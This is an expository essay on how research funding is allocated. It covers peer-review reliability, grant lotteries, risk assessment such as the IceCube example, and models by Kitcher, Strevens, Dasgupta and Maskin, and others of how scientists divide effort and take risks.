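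*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders. Only 3% of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently further from their colleagues than others. About 24% came from some applications being more divisive than others, and 55% had no identifiable source. Reviewers the funder chose for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that retraining reviewers would achieve little and that clearer criteria would help only slightly.

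Low reliability limits how well scores can predict anything. On the standard model of measurement error, the correlation between a score and any later result cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.26, that limit is 0.51. Averaging three such reviewers raises the reliability to 0.51 and the limit to 0.72. Nine reviewers would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.75.

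Reviewers can agree about a proposal and still be wrong. If they were all trained in the same mistaken theory, for example, they would probably all reject a proposal to overturn it. Disagreement may also be informative, for instance when one reviewer understands a method that the others have never used.

Averaging reviewers' scores discards information about how much they disagree. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that agencies that rely on average scores disadvantage novel ideas, which seldom get high marks from everyone. On a scale of 1 to 7, a conventional proposal with scores of 6, 6 and 6 beats a novel one with 7, 7 and 3. The scale also limits how strongly a reviewer can favor a project. One who thinks a project has a small chance of a result 100 times as valuable as usual still cannot give it more than a 7.

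### Peer review and lotteries in a simulated field

If reviewers cannot rank good proposals, a funder might draw lots among them. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* uses a computer simulation to compare drawing lots with ranking by reviewers. The model represents a field of research as a landscape where each point is a possible project and similar projects are close together. The height of a point represents how significant the project's findings would be. The hills have random sizes and locations.

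Scientists in the model spend a few years on the project at their location. When the grant ends, they add the significance of their result to the field's total, try to move to the highest neighbouring point, and compete with newcomers for another grant. A discovery lowers the value of repeating it, and a major one can also raise new hills in the landscape by opening up a line of research.

Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund. One always picks the projects that would be most significant, which only an all-knowing funder could do. Another, which represents peer review, estimates a project's significance from the results of similar past projects. A third funds only those who already have grants, and a fourth chooses by lottery.

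In simulations, funding rules with a random element produced significantly more than peer review did on large landscapes. The simulated reviewers have information only about the parts of the landscape that have already been explored, so they keep funding work there. A lottery gives candidates who start somewhere new the same chance as the others. The advantage depended on the size of the landscape, since an equal chance matters more when there is a lot of unexplored ground for each scientist.

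Some of the model's assumptions favour the lottery. All the scientists are equally able and complete every project, so a lottery may fund a trivial study but never a botched one. Real reviewers also know things besides the results of similar projects, such as whether a method violates a law of physics. The result is also hard to apply. To know whether a field is large enough for a lottery, a funder would have to estimate how much is left to discover in it, which is close to what the reviewers could not judge.

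### Lotteries in practice

Several funders now select projects partly by lottery. *Mavericks and lotteries* describes New Zealand's Health Research Council, which began its Explorer Grants in 2013 to encourage novel ideas, and the Volkswagen Foundation, which changed the selection process of its Experiment! programme in 2017. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) names others, including the British Academy. Most of these funders have reviewers reject proposals below a quality standard, then give the rest an equal chance.

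These programmes show that respectable funders are willing to draw lots, but they don't show that the winning projects are better than those a panel would have chosen. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* traces support for such policies partly to modelling work, including Avin's. To compare the results, a funder would have to split similar applications between a panel and a draw, then follow both groups for years.

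A draw can also be hard to defend because, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* objects, a proposal may win while a clearly stronger one loses, if both were above the threshold. A funder can avoid this by drawing lots only among proposals that the reviewers cannot separate. Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers identify the top 20% and that the agency then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. But in their NIH data the top 2% did better than the others, which suggests that the line might be there. An agency with money for a tenth of its applications could fund those 2% outright and draw the remaining 8% from the next 18%.

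A lottery would save little effort if it still required full proposals, although supporters often give saved effort as a reason for using one. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had taken part in two funders' schemes and estimated that the application process costs 13% of the value of the grants, with applicants bearing 89% of this. The figures are rough because only 11% of the people contacted replied. For a £1 million grant, the process would cost £130,000, of which reviewers and administrators would bear about £14,000. A lottery with full proposals could save at most that £14,000, and less if reviewers still checked whether proposals met the threshold. Asking for shorter proposals would save more.

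For comparison, within the top 20% of NIH scores, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about five points. At 9.6 citations a point, each grant would produce about 48 more citations, about a sixth of the average of 291 in Li and Agha's sample. If even a tenth of this increase were due to real foresight, and citations were a fair measure of gain, it would roughly justify the reviewers' time. So the case for lotteries shouldn't rest on saving that time. It is stronger in the fields Avin's model describes, where reviewers' knowledge of the past draws money away from unexplored topics.

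Bedessem (2019), who also criticizes classical peer review, suggests that having more people evaluate and select projects may be better, if the practical conditions can be worked out.

### Asking about risk in parts

A single score mixes the chance that a project will succeed with the value of success. Franzoni and Stephan suspect that panels focus on reasons a project might fail and neglect what success would be worth. They propose asking five separate questions. Their example is IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole with more than 5,000 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice. The sensors detect flashes when neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, hit an atom.

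| Question | Answer for IceCube |
|---|---|
| What can the project find? | Neutrinos from outside the solar system, and the direction they came from |
| How likely is the method to work? | Nobody knew how deep the clear ice was or how hard it would be to drill |
| If the method works, how likely is the result to occur? | It depends on how often events in space produce neutrinos that the sensors could detect |
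| What else might the project find? | Supernovae, and the properties of deep ice |
| How much would the finding be worth? | Less if a rival observatory finds the same thing |

Reviewers would answer with probabilities and a value from 0 to 100. Suppose a method has a 40% chance of working, and if it works, there is a 50% chance of a result worth 90. The main goal then contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 90 = 18 units. An 80% chance of a by-product worth 15 adds 12 units, for a total of 30. A panel that considered only the main goal would see a project with a 20% chance of success.

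Franzoni and Stephan also want reviewers to report the range of possible values, because two projects with the same expected value can carry very different risks. A Cochrane review, which combines the existing studies of a medical treatment, is almost certain to succeed, and its value varies little. The cancer drug ipilimumab went into trials after similar approaches had done badly, so it had a small chance of success, but success would be very valuable. The drug did succeed, and it proved very valuable. Franzoni and Stephan think that the average of the scenarios' expected values means little. They are right about the average, because it falls whenever a reviewer lists another unlikely scenario, but the sum of those values is the project's expected gain if the scenarios are mutually exclusive.

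The form's question about what else a project might find allows for modal uncertainty but can't remove it, as IceCube's history shows. The physicists first assumed that they would find clear ice at a depth of about 500 metres. They were wrong by about 1,000 metres, and their first sensors sat among bubbles that scattered the light. They realised only afterwards that these sensors made an extremely sensitive detector of supernovae. A reviewer in the 1980s would probably have misjudged the depth and failed to foresee that the sensors could detect supernovae.

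The funding came in stages, which left more room for error than relying on a forecast. The US National Science Foundation gave the team $50,000 in 1988 to study the ice, then supported a smaller array to test the idea, and began to pay for IceCube itself in 2000. In this case, people got much of their assurance from the research, as Feyerabend said they must, but they got it before most of the money was spent.

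Franzoni and Stephan admit that their method is laborious, and they do not know whether better decisions would justify the extra work for reviewers. An agency could limit the work by using the questions only for large projects or for proposals near the cutoff. Unlike percentile scores, the answers are something the agency could check. Among projects whose methods reviewers gave a 30% chance of working, the methods should work in about 30 of every 100. For a fair check, the agency would have to choose some projects by lot, since otherwise it would see results only from projects its reviewers liked. If about the same share of methods worked regardless of the probability reviewers gave, the agency could drop that question.

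## One researcher's choice and the community's interest

The value of a project depends partly on who else is working on the problem, so a reviewer could estimate its chance of success perfectly and still misjudge its value. If nine laboratories are already testing a likely hypothesis, a tenth may hardly change the chance of getting an answer, but it may change that chance a lot by testing a less likely hypothesis that everybody else ignores. A researcher's contribution is the difference between what the whole community would probably learn with that researcher on the project and what it would probably learn without them.

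### Dividing researchers among rival methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it, or guess at structures and build models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. Only model-building would have solved the problem, so it remains unsolved.

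Kitcher assumes that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but that each extra person adds less. One formula with this property is

p(n) = p · (1 − e^(−kn)),

where n is the number of workers, p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k is larger when the method responds quickly to extra effort.

Suppose at most one of the two methods can succeed. With n workers, the X-ray method succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and model-building with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). There are three chemists, and if a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning a prize.

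| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that somebody succeeds | Each X-ray chemist's chance of the prize | Each model-builder's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.175 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.300 | 0.113 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.263 | – | 0.088 |

The community does best with two chemists on X-rays and one on models. Under Peirce's rule of equal marginal returns, the third chemist should build models because that adds 0.15 to the chance of success, while a third X-ray chemist would add only 0.075. But the model-builder could raise their own chance of the prize from 0.15 to 0.175 by switching to X-rays. All three chemists therefore use X-rays, and the chance of finding the structure falls from 0.60 to 0.525.

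Kitcher himself reaches a more optimistic conclusion by comparing chemists who want the prize with high-minded ones who all use whichever method is better in itself. With only three chemists, both groups make the mistake of all using that method. In a larger community, the prize-seekers spread out across methods, because each has a smaller chance of winning with a crowded one.

| Number of chemists | Best split (X-rays, models) | Chance of success | Split among prize-seekers | Chance of success | Chance if all use X-rays |
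|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 1 | 0.600 | 3, 0 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 0.750 | 4, 1 | 0.713 | 0.581 |
| 9 | 5, 4 | 0.863 | 6, 3 | 0.853 | 0.599 |

Selfish motives can therefore serve the community well, but Kitcher points out that they can fail if a method needs a critical mass of workers. Suppose that twenty chemists use X-rays, although ten would be enough to give that method its full 60% chance of success. Model-building has no chance with fewer than five people and a 30% chance with five or more. A chemist who switches to model-building alone goes from a 3% chance of the prize to none. But if the head of a five-person laboratory moves the whole group, each member's chance doubles to 6% and the community's chance of success rises from 60% to 90%. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy can make a community more flexible.

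### Working on the weaker theory

Kitcher doubts that Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit solves the problem. He argues that a person who wants true beliefs should normally pursue the better-supported theory too, and that working on a weaker one begins to look rational only for a member of a community. This is too strong, because even a lone investigator can have good reason to begin with an unlikely hypothesis if it is easy to test or would explain a great deal. But belonging to a community gives a researcher a further reason. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Wegener's theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable.

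He also models the choice between two theories, one of which is true. Suppose the better-supported theory has a 55% chance of being true. With everybody working on it, the community gains 100 units if it is true and loses 100 if it is false, for an average gain of 10. If researchers split between the two theories, the community has a 50% chance of settling the question, which is worth 60 units, and otherwise gains nothing. The average gain is then 30, so splitting is better.

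That result depends heavily on the penalty for backing the wrong theory, which Kitcher sets equal to the gain from backing the right one. If work on the wrong theory yielded nothing instead of a loss, putting all the researchers on the better-supported theory would be worth 55 units, and dividing them would be a mistake. The case for division is strongest where a community that backs the wrong theory would find it hard to switch.

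### Credit for coming first

In science, most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens treats this priority rule, like any scheme of scientific rewards, as a way to allocate resources among research programmes. He argues that the rule works especially well when a second success brings society little further benefit.

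For example, a rival laboratory already has an 80% chance of solving problem X. Your laboratory could also work on X, with an independent 80% chance, or take up problem Y, which nobody is studying, with a 50% chance. Solving either problem is worth 100 units, and the two laboratories would be equally likely to solve X first.

| Reward rule | Expected reward for working on X | Expected reward for working on Y |
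|---|---|---|
| Pay for every success | 80 | 50 |
| Pay only the first to succeed | 48 | 50 |
| Pay for what the laboratory adds | 16 | 50 |

A laboratory that earns credit for every success will join the many already working on X, where it adds only 16 units on average. The priority rule makes Y a slightly better choice for the laboratory, but still gives latecomers far too much credit. If the chance of solving Y were 30%, a laboratory seeking priority would choose X, even though working on Y would add nearly twice as much.

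Paying each laboratory for what it adds would give the right answer in both cases, but someone would have to judge what would have happened without the winner. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that it is often impossible to discover how far behind the losers were. They quote the biologist Peter Medawar on an exception, the structure of DNA. Medawar thought Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found it very soon if James Watson and Francis Crick had not. On that view, Watson and Crick's work added only the time by which they beat Pauling, but the priority rule gave them credit for the whole discovery.

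Dasgupta and Maskin find that when the winner takes everything, competing laboratories choose projects that are too similar. Suppose one laboratory uses a method with a 50% chance of working. A second can copy it, so that both succeed or fail together, or try an unrelated method with a 30% chance. If they split the prize whenever both succeed, the second laboratory earns 25% of the prize on average by copying and 22.5% by using the unrelated method. So it copies, which leaves the chance of a solution at 50%, when the unrelated method would have raised it to 65%.

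They also find that competitors take too much risk. Suppose one laboratory has an even chance of a result worth 10 and otherwise gets nothing. Its rival can choose between a guaranteed result worth 9 and an even chance of a result worth 12. If only the better result is rewarded, the rival earns 4.5 on average from the safe project and 6 from the gamble. Society also uses only the better result, but the average value of that result is 9.5 if the rival plays safe and 8.5 if it gambles.

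A race can lower quality as well. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, cite evidence from structural biology that researchers finish projects faster but do them less well when the projects promise more recognition. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence of the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. The objection is serious because, if half of the first reports in a field are wrong, a second laboratory that independently reaches the same result has done something valuable, yet the rule gives it little or no credit. Dasgupta and Maskin explicitly set such confirmations aside when they treat repeated discoveries as worthless.

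### Ranking projects or choosing a portfolio

A funder can correct some of these mistakes by considering the projects it supports as a group. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that society should generally support several projects on any problem worth pursuing, because every project is uncertain.

Ranking proposals one at a time can miss the benefit of funding different methods. Suppose three equally expensive proposals address the same problem. Two use the same method, which has a 50% chance of working, and will succeed or fail together. The third uses an unrelated method with a 40% chance. A funder who can afford two and picks those with the highest chances will fund the two that share a method, and has a 50% chance of a solution. Funding one proposal of each kind raises this chance to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. If the methods relied on contradictory assumptions, so that at most one could work, the chance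 would be 90%.

Diversity isn't valuable in itself, however. If the three proposals addressed different problems, and each solution were worth the same whatever happened to the others, the funder should take the two most likely to succeed. They would yield one solution on average, compared with 0.9 for a mixed pair. Whether two projects tend to succeed together affects how much the total varies but not its average. A funder therefore has to estimate gains jointly when projects answer the same question or make one another easier, but can estimate them separately when they simply add up. Even then, choosing a set of projects within a fixed budget is a knapsack problem.

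Dasgupta and Maskin allow one exception to the case for parallel projects, which is that if returns to scale increase strongly enough, it is better to put the whole budget into one. For example, if a single laboratory with the whole budget would have a 50% chance of success, two independent laboratories with half the budget each are more likely to produce at least one success only if each has a chance above 29%. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 36%. If the two would probably fail for the same reasons, each needs an even higher chance to justify the split.

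One large laboratory is the better choice when the work needs expensive shared equipment or a large team to produce anything, and when no substantially different method is available. Several smaller ones are better when a modest team can test an idea properly and the main doubt is which idea is right.

### Questions far from existing answers

Researchers also affect one another across time, because an answer changes which questions are worth asking next. Carnehl and Schneider (2025), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, model this by placing questions along a line. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, so each known answer helps researchers guess others, less accurately as the distance grows. In their example, proteins with similar chemical sequences tend to have similar shapes, so one known shape helps biologists predict others.

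In the model, knowledge is valuable because it improves decisions. For each question, society can act on its best guess or do nothing, and it acts only if the guess is precise enough. One unit of distance is how far a question can be from a single known answer before a guess based on that answer becomes too uncertain to act on. Values in the table are multiples of the value of one isolated answer.

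| Question | Uncertainty beforehand (variance) | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit beyond all known answers | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 units beyond | 3 | 1.50 |
| 6 units beyond | 6 | 1.15 |
| Middle of a 3-unit gap between known answers | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Middle of a 6-unit gap | 1.5 | 1.85 |

A question very close to a known answer is worth little because people could already guess its answer. A very distant one leaves a wide stretch in between where guesses are poor. The best distance outside the known region is 3 units. Filling a gap between known answers is worth even more if the gap is wider than about 4.3 units, and the best gap is slightly over 6 units wide.

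The cost of finding an answer with a given probability is proportional to the uncertainty about it beforehand. A question in the middle of a 6-unit gap therefore costs half as much to study as one 3 units beyond the frontier, and its answer is worth more.

This can justify what Carnehl and Schneider call a moonshot, research on a question more distant than the one with the best immediate return. A researcher who jumps 6 units gets an answer worth only 1.15, but leaves a gap that is worth 1.85 for the next researcher to fill. Going 3 units and then another 3 yields the same total value of 3, because both routes end with the same answers, but more of that value comes early. The advantage of the jump is that the next researcher has an easier and more valuable question, works harder on it and is more likely to succeed.

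Carnehl and Schneider find that moonshots are worthwhile when the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. That makes sense, since later researchers need little encouragement if research is cheap, and the moonshot itself will probably fail if research is very expensive. Gans (2025) confirms in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* that the argument depends on costs. In a version of the model with two periods and no costs, it is never best to push the frontier outwards and then return to fill the new gap.

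Funders can encourage research by lowering its cost or by rewarding discoveries. Lower costs alone never produce a moonshot in this model. Even if research were free, a researcher working beyond the frontier would choose the most valuable question, which is 3 units away, and would need an extra reward to choose one 6 units away. Citations can have a similar effect. According to Gans, giving much more credit for unique contributions than for shared ones encourages researchers to expand knowledge, while generous credit for shared contributions leads them to spend too long filling gaps.

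A funder would find the exact distances hard to use. Biologists can compare protein sequences, but nobody has a scale for how far a new theory of gravity is from the current one. The model also treats all questions as equally important and assumes that an answer's value doesn't depend on what the answer is. It therefore can't account for a result like the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, which was important because of what was found.

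### Why encouraging effort discourages risk

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, laboratories take too many risks, but funders usually complain that researchers take too few. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers review studies that suggest funding is biased against risky science. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) report that some scientists blame the National Institutes of Health's emphasis on preliminary findings.

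Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, offer an explanation for researchers' caution that doesn't depend on reviewers. The scientific community sees a researcher's publications but not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. A researcher with no results may have tried a risky project or may have been idle. To encourage hard work, the community has to reward success more than failure, which makes a project that will probably fail less attractive. Researchers also dislike risking their livelihoods.

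An invented case has the same structure. Pay comes out of the value of the research, and a researcher's well-being is the square root of their pay, minus 1 if they work hard. A researcher who doesn't work produces nothing.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with hard work | 90% | 40% |
| Value of a success | 10 | 25 |
| Average value | 9 | 10 |
| Researcher's well-being if the community can see effort | 2.00 | 2.16 |
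| Pay after success, if it cannot | 9.6 | 19.5 |
| Pay after failure, if it cannot | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Researcher's average well-being, if it cannot | 1.98 | 1.92 |

If effort were visible, the community could reward all hard workers equally. Researchers would then prefer a system where everyone takes the risky project, because it produces more to share. When effort is hidden, the gap between the rewards for success and failure has to be large enough to make hard work worthwhile. The risky project needs a much larger gap because hard work on it succeeds less often, and for researchers the added uncertainty about rewards outweighs the extra output. They are better off with rewards that favour the safe project, although science gains less.

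A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could get the risky research by choosing the larger gap, but this would leave the researchers worse off. Gross and Bergstrom argue that science largely governs itself, so researchers choose the rewards that suit them. This also explains the conflict with Dasgupta and Maskin, who assume that effort is visible and, when they analyze risk, that laboratories care only about average returns. A rich company racing for a patent may fit that description better than a postdoctoral researcher with two years left on a contract.

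Curry, in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, questions whether effort is hard to observe, since managers could track it and perhaps reward it directly. Gross and Bergstrom answer that supervisors do see effort but mostly reward people according to their standing in the wider community. This describes current practice but doesn't show that a university couldn't reward effort directly. Gross and Bergstrom also exclude very large projects, such as those in high-energy physics, where the need to coordinate huge teams makes effort visible to everyone.

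Curry's other objection is that the model gives an unpublishable study no scientific value, although a null result can save others from repeating the work. The objection is stronger than he makes it, because a careful report of a failed experiment is also evidence that somebody did the work. If the community rewarded such reports, it could distinguish bold failures from idleness and would need a smaller gap in pay. But a dull, safe experiment can also produce a careful null result, so reviewers would still have to judge whether the attempt was worth making.

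Evidence on actual researchers fits part of the explanation. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a study of biomedicine and chemistry, finds that scientists avoid most opportunities for risky, high-impact work but take more risks than they would if they only wanted citations. Prize-winners used novel strategies more often than other authors. This doesn't show that taking risks is a good career choice, because people who took similar risks and failed aren't among the prize-winners.

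### What follows for grants

Prizes and patents pay only for finished work, so they leave the researcher with all the risk. Grants pay in advance. Carnehl and colleagues argue that this suits research whose success nobody can define beforehand. The Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had an exact criterion for success, but few open-ended projects do. Grants also reach people who cannot pay for equipment themselves. But a researcher may take the money and do little.

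Their main advice is that funders pay grants in stages and monitor the work, so that they can abandon a bad project. Stages also give researchers a reason to work. But if renewal depends on early success, a staged grant recreates the problem that Gross and Bergstrom describe. Reviewers would do better to ask whether the researcher carried out an informative test than whether the result was positive.

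Grant rules also affect who applies. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani in which good researchers expect good reviews, so the effort of writing a proposal deters weaker researchers. If reviews become less accurate, more weak researchers apply. Partial lotteries make the outcome more random still and may not encourage applicants to improve their proposals.

The same model shows a fault in dividing money among fields in proportion to the amounts their applicants request, as the European Research Council has done. This method moves money to fields with less reliable reviewing. If applicants in one field can predict reviewers' verdicts exactly, and the agency funds a fifth of all requests, then out of 100 researchers only the 20 who expect to win apply. The field's budget shrinks to match, so only 4 of them can win. Then only those 4 apply, and the field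 keeps shrinking until nobody applies. Real reviewers are never that predictable, but Adda and Ottaviani found the predicted kind of shift when the Council changed how it applied the rule.

### What researchers know and what they want

Kitcher's chemists know the chance of success for each method and number of workers, which no real chemist does. Kitcher replies that this idealises a judgement scientists already make when they think too many or too few people are using a method. The three-chemist example supports him, because its best split doesn't require precise figures. Model-building has a 30% chance in the example, but two chemists should still use X-rays and one should build models if that chance is anywhere between 15% and 40%. It can't be higher than 40%, because at most one method can succeed and X-rays have a 60% chance with unlimited effort.

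A researcher's mistake can help the community. Suppose one of the three chemists wrongly puts model-building's chance of success at 40%. This chemist expects a 0.20 chance of the prize from building models, compared with 0.175 from joining the others, and so builds models, which raises the community's chance of success to 0.60. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models of how researchers divide their work, likewise traces many of the benefits of dividing research to differences among researchers. But the chemist's mistake helps only because it favors model-building, and a chemist who underestimated model-building would join the others.

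A harder objection is that researchers often don't know which approaches exist. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who criticise both Kitcher and Strevens, instead model research as a landscape whose shape scientists learn only by exploring it. Avin later used a landscape to model lotteries. Johanna Thoma's version of the model suggests that a mixture of explorers and people who develop known areas can benefit everyone, but that the explorers always make fewer significant discoveries themselves. Thoma proposes a bonus for novelty to make up for this. Carnehl and Schneider similarly argue for rewarding distant questions, although their model has little else in common with Thoma's.

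The models can also seem too cynical, since many scientists care more about their subject than about prizes. Kitcher allows for other motives and notes that perseverance or loyalty to a group can keep people on an unpopular approach. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) offers another reply, in which nobody needs to seek credit. In its simulations, laboratories that earn more credit are more likely to pass on their way of working, so cautious laboratories become more common if risky work seldom earns credit. Increasing the reward for risky successes reverses this, as it would if scientists deliberately pursued credit. A funder may therefore be able to predict which way a change in rewards will push researchers without knowing what motivates them, although selection would probably take longer than researchers changing their minds.
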